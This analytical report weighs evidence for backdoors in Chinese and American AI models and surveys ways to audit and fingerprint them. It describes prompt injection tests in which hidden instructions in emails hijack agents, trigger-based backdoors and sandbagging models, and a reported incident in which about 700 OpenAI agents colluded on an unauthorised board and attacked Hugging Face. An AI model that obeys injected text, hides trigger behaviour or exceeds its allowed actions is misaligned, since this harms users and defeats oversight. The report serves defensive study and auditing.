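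In the main comparison, the researchers asked each model for the same software with and without a statement that it was for a US federal agency. With that statement, Qwen's vulnerability score rose by 130%, MiniMax's by 20% and DeepSeek's by 5%, according to Fox News. Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

Booz Allen says the study included more than 2,800 trials, but far fewer are relevant to this comparison. The technical appendix to its *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 runs, of which the researchers scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If the runs were evenly spread, that is about 200 per model, or fewer than eight for each of the 27 phrases tested. The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison probably uses more runs than that. Even so, DeepSeek's 5% could easily be chance, yet Booz Allen counts DeepSeek among the three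 of four Chinese models that it says wrote more vulnerable code for the US government.

Qwen's 130% is harder to dismiss, and it looks more like sabotage than any other published result, but Booz Allen does not call it that. In its report, Booz Allen says that the models did not insert backdoors into the programs they wrote, and that "we do not have proof" that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Yet in its press release, Booz Allen (2026) said that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which sounds like deliberate concealment. Standard scanners missed many of the flaws, but scanners also miss many accidental flaws.

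A comparison with other governments would help to explain Qwen's result. Booz Allen also ran prompts for a Chinese central government agency, but its headline figures compare only prompts for the American agency and prompts that named no customer. If Qwen writes equally poor code for the Chinese agency, bias against the American government cannot be the cause. The model might, for example, be reproducing clumsy government software from its training text.

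Booz Allen also tested only one American model, which was expensive and closed. A cheap American open-weight model might have done as badly as Qwen, so the study can't separate the effect of a model's country from the effect of its quality or price.

In another test, Booz Allen asked the models to build tools for US agencies relating to either China or Russia, such as software to detect each country's hackers. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But in Booz Allen's chart of refusals on China-related tasks, no model refused more than 80% of the time. The tendency is probably real, and Chinese content rules are enough to explain it. It also does less damage than a hidden flaw, because a programmer can see a refusal and use another model.

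Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, had the best code quality results of the four Chinese models. This could have mildly reassured a Cursor customer who knew the base model's name, although Cursor's training had changed the model. Booz Allen still recommends banning all four from US government systems and critical infrastructure. It also promotes its own ability to test foreign models, and a ban on untrusted models would create work for firms that decide which models to trust, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the Qwen test.

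Political influence can reach American models as well. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can affect how models answer questions about China. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments in countries that restrict political speech as in freer ones. A model can learn either tendency from text shaped by censorship, without anyone planting it deliberately.

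### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested whether agents can be hijacked, which concerns the furniture retailer more directly. Evaluators give an agent an ordinary job in a simulated office and hide hostile instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that it will read. They then check whether the agent carries out the attacker's task. The attack is prompt injection, so a failure points to weak safeguards rather than a backdoor.

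In September 2025, CAISI published test results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than frontier American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. A retailer whose agent could email customers would have had good reason to avoid R1-0528.

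This average doesn't show buyers how gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the evaluation, did by itself. Gpt-oss would have been the fairest comparison with DeepSeek's models, which are also open-weight.

Ten months later, a different Chinese model did much better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 publicly known attacks tested hijacked GLM-5.2. The test covered four attacker tasks, and the evaluators picked the strongest attack for each model in advance. They then used an automated system to search for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. That search covered only one attacker task, which is a narrow basis for a ranking.

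CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It ran the American models with their developers' protective systems, as customers would use them, and the Chinese weights without any added protection, as a company hosting them itself might. Both choices are realistic, but part of the American advantage may come from the protective systems rather than the models, and an agent builder using GLM-5.2 could add its own protection.

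*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes CAISI's work with the UK AI Security Institute, the security firm Gray Swan and several AI companies. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. Some models failed far more often than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on less robust models too, but attacks that worked on less robust models rarely worked on robust ones. An agent builder that picks a less robust base model to save money therefore also exposes its customers to attacks that criminals developed against more robust models.

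CAISI sells nothing, but it is not entirely independent of politics. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 good marks, which suggests that its testers were not simply looking for reasons to condemn Chinese models.

CAISI's coverage is uneven. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, although the model later appeared as a comparison in the GLM-5.2 assessment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well the model could attack other systems, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A retailer could not learn from that assessment whether a thief's email could hijack a refund agent built on Kimi K3.

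A tester can also miss a tendency by testing in the wrong language. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. Buyers of Chinese models should expect such censorship, but an American company that tested only in English would have seen little of it.

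### Whether anyone has found a planted backdoor

None of these tests found a planted backdoor in a Chinese model. In August 2026, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* reported that, according to Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World, nobody had ever publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model. According to the business news outlet KrASIA, AI researchers are sceptical about such backdoors but unwilling to rule them out, partly because the developers withhold their training data.

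Zhou's statement fits the published evidence, but it covers only public findings about major models, not the classified annex to the House committees' November report. A failed search is also weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, unless the searchers were likely to find one without knowing its trigger.

To document a backdoor in a released model, someone would need to show that a specific condition reliably produces a harmful action, and have evidence that a person put the backdoor there, such as training records or a witness. Qwen partly meets the first requirement, since it seems to write worse code on average when told the code is for a federal agency. No published evidence meets the second requirement for any released model.

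An incident that became public a few days after Zhou's statement shows how easily people might mistake another fault for a backdoor. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached the public internet during a controlled test by Frontier Security, an American start-up. A dispute followed over whether the model had misbehaved or the testers had set up the environment badly. The retailer would care either way, but the incident is not evidence that Moonshot planted anything, and American agents have done similar things.

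### Hidden tracking in Claude Code

The clearest case of a company secretly adding a function to a widely used AI agent is Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic. On 8 July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a "security backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, from April to late June (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). According to the database, the program could send information to Anthropic without the user's consent, including the user's location and "identity-related identifiers" (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*).

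Anthropic had confirmed part of the accusation the week before, acknowledging that it had put hidden code in Claude Code to track users' locations. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user with the discovery. The code checked whether people who connected through a proxy (an intermediary server) were in China or had links to a Chinese AI lab, then signalled the result through barely visible changes to the system prompt.

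Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the product, said Anthropic had launched the code in March as an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the company had since adopted stronger measures and would remove the code in the next day's release. Anthropic also said that people in China were never allowed to use Claude Code. These replies give a plausible motive, but they don't address the complaint that the company had not told users what the program was doing.

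Anthropic deliberately added a function to Claude Code, kept it from users and set it to respond to particular conditions. In those respects the function resembles a backdoor, and the evidence for it is stronger than for any alleged backdoor in a Chinese model, because Anthropic admitted it. But the function was in ordinary program code, not in Claude's weights. A user could find it by examining the program, and Anthropic could remove it with an update. An agent builder that used the Claude model with its own software would not have had this code in its product.

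"Backdoor" also suggests more than the evidence supports. The reported code flagged certain users, which is far less than letting Anthropic control their computers or copy their files. The accusers also had their own interests in the dispute. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July, and Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of distilling its models. The Chinese ministry that called undisclosed tracking a backdoor has claimed more than it has shown, as have American lawmakers who warn of backdoors in Chinese models without giving an example.

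The ministry's warning did at least name the exact versions, so a company could check which of its computers had the code. But a retailer that had bought an agent without knowing it contained Claude Code could not have used the warning.

### American agents that exceed their instructions

Developers and government institutes have also reported unintended behaviour in American models. The most serious case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's software scored them.

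Nobody is known to have planted this behaviour. It looks more like the shortcuts that Cursor's model found during reinforcement learning, because training that rewards results can also reward methods the developer did not intend. But the OpenAI agents were in a hacking test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent that answers shoppers would break its rules.

Ordinary evaluations have found milder examples. CAISI checked whether agents given a set of 40 security exercises had looked up answers online instead of solving them. It identified three cases with OpenAI's GPT-5 and one with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but none with the Anthropic, DeepSeek or Alibaba models it tested. Four cases are too few to rank developers, but they show that an American model may have earned part of a high score in a way the testers did not intend, which matters to agent builders who choose models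 by score.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not copy an American ban on Chinese models but concentrate on making AI development safe, using the expertise of its AI Security Institute. These incidents, all in American models, support part of that argument.

An upstream developer can learn about such behaviour long before its customers do, because it runs more tests than any agent builder could afford and can examine what happened in training. If the developer of the retailer's base model has seen agents use tools beyond their assigned task, the agent builder needs to know before it connects the refund system, and the retailer needs to know before it sets the largest refund the agent may pay without approval.

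However, others sometimes learn of a problem before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A retailer that asked for a list of known problems when it signed the contract would therefore also need to be told of any the developer found later.

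## Whether an audit can find a hidden behaviour

A developer can warn its customers only about problems that somebody has found. An audit is a deliberate search for problems that nobody has found yet. The argument for testing models instead of restricting them by origin assumes that an audit can find a hidden behaviour even when the auditor does not know what triggers it.

An auditor's options depend on access. Anyone who can message the furniture retailer's agent can sample its answers. The agent builder can also record how the agent uses its tools. Someone with the weights can also look for traces of a trigger, measure the model's internal activity, or compare the model with an earlier version.

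### Sampling the agent's answers

In the simplest audit, a tester sends the agent many prompts, then reads the answers or has another model grade them. A tester can do this with any product, even if the seller keeps everything else secret.

A tester who does not know the trigger can hit it only by luck. If each test prompt has a probability p of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of n prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million and n at 10,000, that chance is about 1%. Raising it to 95% would take about three million prompts, and a thief could choose a phrase much rarer than one in a million.

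The calculation also assumes that the backdoor works every time. In the largest model that Zhan and colleagues tested after fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor worked in only 7% of tests that included the trigger. At that rate, the tester would need about 43 million prompts.

Sampling works much better for accidental faults. If the retailer's agent pastes in the wrong customer's order history once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, 30,000 realistic test conversations have about a 95% chance of including the error. Somebody still has to check the answers against the order database to notice it.

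A tester who knows who trained the model can also improve the odds by guessing, as CrowdStrike did with its prompts about Tibet.

Even a tester who knows the trigger can miss a hidden behaviour. *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, a forum post, points out that software often rewrites a prompt before the model receives it, for instance by cutting or summarising a long input. If that step removes the trigger, the model answers normally and the tester wrongly concludes that it is robust. The tester can easily avoid this mistake by checking the exact text that reached the model.

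### Recording what the agent does

An agent builder can run a copy of its agent in a test environment with an imitation order database, email account and refund system. The builder adds decoys, such as the address of an invented customer or a password that doesn't work, then gives the agent ordinary jobs and records every tool request. None of these jobs requires sending that address to an outside server, so a request to do so is clear evidence of a fault, and nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds suspicious. Boisvert and colleagues counted leaks in their experiments in much the same way.

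Recording can reveal a hidden behaviour only if something triggers it, and the tester may not know the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that sends out login details only when the date it receives falls in 2026. A buyer who tested it in December 2025 with the real date would have recorded nothing unusual. A careful tester would also try other dates, but nobody can try every possible condition. The builder can keep recording after launch, but may then learn of a leak only after losing a real customer's data.

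A busy agent produces far more records than people can read, so companies want software to pick out the suspicious ones. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether a detector trained on one model's records also works on another's. The study used 1,198 records, half of them compromised, from agents running on six commercial models. Software calculated 51 measurements for each record, such as how long the steps took, how often the agent read files and how much data it sent out. Sanna trained each detector on 160 records from a single model, then tested it on new records from all six.

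The detectors were right 92.7% of the time on average on new records from the same model, but only 49.2% of the time on records from other models, which is no better than chance. Several of the measurements that varied most between models were of timing, and Sanna accepts that some of this variation may come from the hosts' computers. An agent builder that changed the base model, or perhaps only the host, could therefore stop the retailer's detector from working without either company noticing.

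Training one detector on the records of all six models brought accuracy back up to 89.8%. Also giving it the name of the model behind each record raised accuracy only slightly, to 90.6%. But a company still has to know which models its agents use before it can collect records from them.

Even these results are probably too optimistic for a backdoor in a base model. Sanna did not change any model's weights and explicitly excluded such backdoors from the study. The compromised agents had either malicious examples in their instructions or tampered tools. Sanna also checked that every compromised record differed noticeably from normal ones on at least two measurements, which made the detectors' task easier. Each model's test set held only 40 records, so one mistake changed a score by 2.5 percentage points.

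### Blind tests of auditors

To test how well auditors find hidden behaviour, researchers have to plant some in a model. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published the results of an auditing game. They had trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model, and to conceal that objective. Teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

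In a later, harder game, auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify them.

Such games need skilled people, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an investigator agent, a language model that questions another model and uses auditing tools. Most of the team work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for the agent to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems.

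The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it and by training on documents that described it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to reveal the behaviour when questioned. The investigator agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

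| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
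| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The helper in the last three rows is another language model that writes many varied prompts. When the investigator had the same techniques but no helper, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it.

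Extra tools sometimes made audits worse. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly one-third as often as those that could only chat with it, and many of their questions pursued theories drawn from the summaries. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators could have the right evidence and still misidentify the behaviour. For example, investigators given a description of a model that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation mistook this for flattery.

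The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against disclosure. The rate fell to 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on these. The contractor in the retailer's supply chain also trained its model on conversations. But nobody would have trained that agent to hide an accidental fault, so 22.2% is probably too low an estimate of the chance of finding one.

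A regulator would need to know how often the investigator reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The benchmark does not measure this, because every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator was instructed to find one. The 14 behaviours also do not include sending customer data to an outsider.

One result is encouraging for the search for triggers. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone. When it had a helper that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model often invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, in effect reproducing its own trigger, so the investigator knew what to test.

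### Reconstructing a trigger

Microsoft's researchers built a scanner on a similar observation. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, a model with a backdoor tends to memorise the examples that planted it. The scanner needs the weights, but no knowledge of the trigger and no further training. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The outputs often include examples from the poisoned training data, with the trigger in them.
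2. It looks for snippets of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each snippet to a few ordinary questions and measures three effects. The model may process the snippet almost separately from the question, its answers may become unusually predictable, and they may depart from its normal answers. The scanner keeps the ten snippets with the strongest combined effect.
4. It tries those ten on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers by more than a fixed amount.

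The researchers first tested the scanner on models that repeated a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. It detected 36 of 41 (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They then tried it on six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, like those in *Sleeper Agents*, and it found a working trigger in five. In the cases it missed, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or failed to rank it among the top ten.

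The scanner does not have to recover a trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Other models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

These are the best published results for finding an unknown trigger, but the conditions were favourable. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the triggers were fixed strings of text. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they did not cover triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker who adapted to the scanner could make a backdoor harder to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

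The scanner's early steps need no description of the backdoor's effect, but its last step has to measure some change in behaviour. The researchers used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. To catch a backdoor that makes an agent email a customer's address to a stranger, somebody would have to add a measure for tool requests and test whether it works.

There is also reason to wait for independent tests of Microsoft's scanner, because it may do worse in them than in Microsoft's own. When the Microsoft team tried two earlier detection methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on its own backdoored models, both detected fewer than their inventors had claimed.

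A method may also produce useful clues without finding a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to a marker of deployment. The method's top-ranked group of phrases was about being deployed, though none of them set off the backdoor. Another model responded to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method found prompts that asked for role-play as an archaic character. Microsoft's scanner would discard such near misses in its last step because they do not change the model's answers, but a person could use them to decide what to try next.

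### Measuring activity inside the model

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. An auditor who has the weights can run contrasting pairs of prompts through the model, record the activations and fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that separates the two groups. The probe can then score any new prompt as the model processes it.

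Probes have worked very well on models with planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a study that used probes to detect when such a model was about to misbehave. The probes had a more than 99% chance of ranking a randomly chosen triggered prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of them were built from general pairs of prompts that did not contain the trigger.

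Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such techniques require prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor would not normally have. The two accounts are compatible, because an auditor may be able to build a probe without the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Probes are therefore more useful as an alarm on a working agent than as a test before purchase. The host could run one on every message to the retailer's agent and stop a refund if the alarm went off. The retailer could do this itself only if it ran the model.

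Other tools are used to interpret the activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can understand. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, used this tool on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the change of language. Turning off certain other features suppressed the change.

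The Inria team knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. A company could do the same after an incident, once it had the message that set off the refund. *AuditBench* is a better guide to how useful these tools are to an auditor who has no known trigger to start from. On one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, investigators succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. With either of two tools that only varied the prompts, they succeeded in 15. Averaged over all the models, the tools that read or changed internal activity also did worse than the best of those that only varied the prompts.

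Access to the weights still matters, because those helpers have to supply the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model can refuse to allow it. An outside auditor can therefore examine Qwen more thoroughly than a model available only through its developer's service.

### Comparing a model with its relatives

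An auditor who has both a model and the version it came from can compare them directly to look for what the training in between changed. The auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other, or run the same prompts through both models and compare the activations. Large differences on a certain subject suggest that the later training concerned that subject.

The evidence comes mainly from models that researchers fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent the differences between models' activations before and after fine-tuning, and that it identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training leaves compact traces, which may make such models easier to audit than models whose faults arose more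 diffusely.

Comparing the retailer's model with the original Qwen weights might reveal a backdoor that the contractor added, but it would not reveal one that was already in Qwen, because both versions would contain it. The comparison should also work less well after very heavy retraining such as Cursor's, because the planted change would be one of a great many.

This kind of audit is impossible unless the auditor knows which base model to compare against. If the agent builder withholds the name, the auditor first has to identify the base model from the agent model's weights or outputs.

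### What the mathematics rules out

All these methods might improve, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no audit can ever be certain. They imagine a bank that pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier, which sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

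When the auditor can only submit applications and see the decisions, their proof covers any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. The backdoor responds only to an input that carries a valid code. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of computing will find even one application on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Seeing examples of altered applications would not help the auditor create new ones. The researchers also show that such a backdoor can survive further training.

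An auditor who can also inspect the weights is harder to fool, and the proof for that case covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on a technique called random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. If the company trains the model correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with the weights and all the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of which also underlie modern cryptography, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

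Neither proof applies to a large language model whose weights an auditor can read. The proof for all classifiers does not cover an auditor who reads the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The proof that does cover such an auditor applies only to much simpler networks. The proofs show that detection cannot be guaranteed for some kinds of machine learning model, but not that Moonshot or Meta could hide an undetectable backdoor in a model they release. Nobody has proved that detection can be guaranteed for language models either.

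Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more reassuring result about attackers who can only poison training data. If such an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, the model can learn it only from examples the attacker has labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the attacker's procedure and obtain a working copy of the rule.

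The defender's copy has the same error rates as the backdoor itself. If the backdoor fails on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and activates by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the copy's overall error is at most the larger of the two. If an attacker chose a rule too complicated for a defender to learn, the model could not learn it from the poisoned data either.

Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they received more examples. When the rule was as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

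However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko separates reconstructing a rule from discovering that a backdoor exists, and the theorem covers only reconstruction, so it doesn't help an auditor who has never seen a triggered input. It would help after an incident, if the retailer had logs of dozens of suspicious refunds and wanted to block similar messages without guessing at each new variation.

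The theorem also covers only part of what an upstream developer could do. An outsider who plants documents on the web can act only through training data, but a developer also controls the random numbers and the weights, which Kaneko notes are what existing cryptographic backdoors use. The theorem therefore offers the least reassurance about developers under government pressure, who are the main worry of people who want to restrict models by origin.

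Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. They suggest that a trainer could prove it had followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers that the customer supplied or could check. That might work for a bank that specifies the training and only rents computing power. It is much harder when the supplier also contributes the expertise, as the developer of a base model does. Until someone solves that problem, a buyer has to rely partly on controls around the agent, which Truong-Le and colleagues call containment.

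### How much to trust an alarm

Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. A repository that scans 100,000 models will have 100 with backdoors and 99,900 without. The scanner will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models will have a backdoor.

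The rate of one in 1,000 is only for illustration, since nobody knows the real one. But the same problem affects the monitoring of agents in use. Sanna considers a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 1% are compromised. The study's best detector would catch about 93 of those 100 sessions and wrongly flag about 700 others, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real.

For rare backdoors, lowering the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than catching the last few bad models. If the repository's scanner flagged only one clean model in 1,000, almost half of its alarms would be genuine. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models it was tested on, but that is too few to show that its false-alarm rate is this low. A scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would also clear all 13 about half the time. Microsoft would need to test about 3,000 clean models, with none flagged,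 to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

A false alarm takes less work to deal with when the scanner reports a suspected trigger rather than only a score. Microsoft's scanner does this, so an engineer can add that text to a few prompts and see how the model responds.

In the repository example, passing the audit lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500, but only for the kinds of backdoor that the audit detects 90% of the time.

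Anyone who scans many models should therefore investigate alarms before publishing them. In the example, a regulator that published the first list of flagged models would name about 55 clean models for every backdoored one.

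## Whether a model's origin can be verified without the seller's word

If a regulator finds a backdoor in a popular base model, it will want to check every product built on that model, including those whose sellers deny using it. Fynn identified Cursor's base model from a label that leaked in internet traffic, but investigators can't count on a leak. They can examine the models instead, and what they can establish depends on their access:

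- If they have the weights of both models, they can test whether the two are related by descent.
- If they can only send prompts to the product, they can test whether its answers are unusually close to those of a known base model.
- If a host says which model it runs, they can test whether its answers match those of the genuine model.

Researchers call the measurements they use to trace a model's descent fingerprints.

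### Comparing two sets of weights

The strongest evidence comes from the weights. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) relies on an arbitrary feature of every language model, the order of the numbers in its embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model stores for each token it knows. In Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-0.5B model, each list has 896 numbers. Shuffling the 896 positions in the same way throughout the model would leave its answers exactly the same, so almost nothing in training pushes the order to change. A model built on Qwen's weights therefore keeps Qwen's order, while one trained from random numbers ends up with its own.

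The comparison has five steps:

1. The investigator takes the tokens that both models know and collects their embeddings from each model.
2. She calculates the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's.
3. She finds the one-to-one pairing of positions that comes closest to this rotation, and adds up how well the paired positions agree. With n positions, the total c can be at most n.
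4. She estimates how easily two unrelated models could reach that total by luck. The probability p is at most about n! × e^(−c²/2). Here n! is the number of possible pairings, and multiplying by it allows for her having picked the best one.
5. If p is tiny, she repeats the comparison on other weights to see which layers correspond.

As a hard test, Zhang and Goldstein threw away Qwen2.5-0.5B's embeddings, gave the model a different vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, the comparison's score, c, was 94.5. With 896 positions, a score below about 102 could be due to chance, so this was not evidence of a shared origin. By the end of training, c had reached 325.9, all 896 positions matched Qwen's order, and p was about 10^−20,806.

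The method classified every pair of models correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, while four rival methods scored between 81.2% and 99.6%. LeaFBench has no pruned models (ones shrunk by removing parts) or enlarged ones, so Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 more models and report that they identified every known relationship.

The researchers also tested whether training on the same web pages could make two models look alike. They trained four small models, using two random starting points and two datasets. Models matched only when they shared a starting point, even if their training data differed.

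A match shows that two models started from the same weights, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet answer such questions, and they accept that some deliberate disguises might defeat it. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to draw a finer distinction, between models that share a base and models that only belong to the same series.

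Companies can already use a simpler tool, a free toolkit Cisco released in April 2026 that compares two models' architecture, token vocabulary and weights (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage* reports that it was right on 96.4% of 111 test pairs. All four errors were failures to detect a relationship after extreme distillation or major structural changes. The toolkit raised no false alarms, but the published scores imply that only about 55 of the pairs were unrelated, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

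### Recognising a base model from its answers

The furniture retailer can't compare weights unless the agent builder hands them over. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only sending prompts to the model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derived model still tends to pick the same next token as its parent.

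Suppose the retailer suspects that its agent runs on Qwen.

1. A tester picks about 3,000 short random texts whose next token is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. She gives each text to the agent's model, to Qwen and to several control models, and records the next token from each. The controls should resemble Qwen in purpose and ability but must not be ancestors of the agent's model.
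3. She calculates how often the agent's model agrees with Qwen, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. She uses a standard statistical test to check whether the agreement with Qwen is higher than the agreement with each control. A correction for making several comparisons keeps the overall risk of a false alarm from sampling luck at 5%.
5. She concludes that the model derives from Qwen only if Qwen beats every control.

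If she suspects no particular model, she can start with a list of candidates, pick the closest and test it against all the others.

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether prompting a model can reveal its parent, the model it was derived from. They used more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, they found the parent of 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches they reported were correct. When they started with one suspected parent, nearly every match was correct.

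On the larger of two benchmarks, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derived models identified from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95% to 92%, because a larger sample also picks up small resemblances unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered far more. With only four controls, picked at random from that benchmark's varied collection, fewer than 10% of matches were correct. A tester who compares a coding model only with general chat models may mistake any other coding model for its parent.

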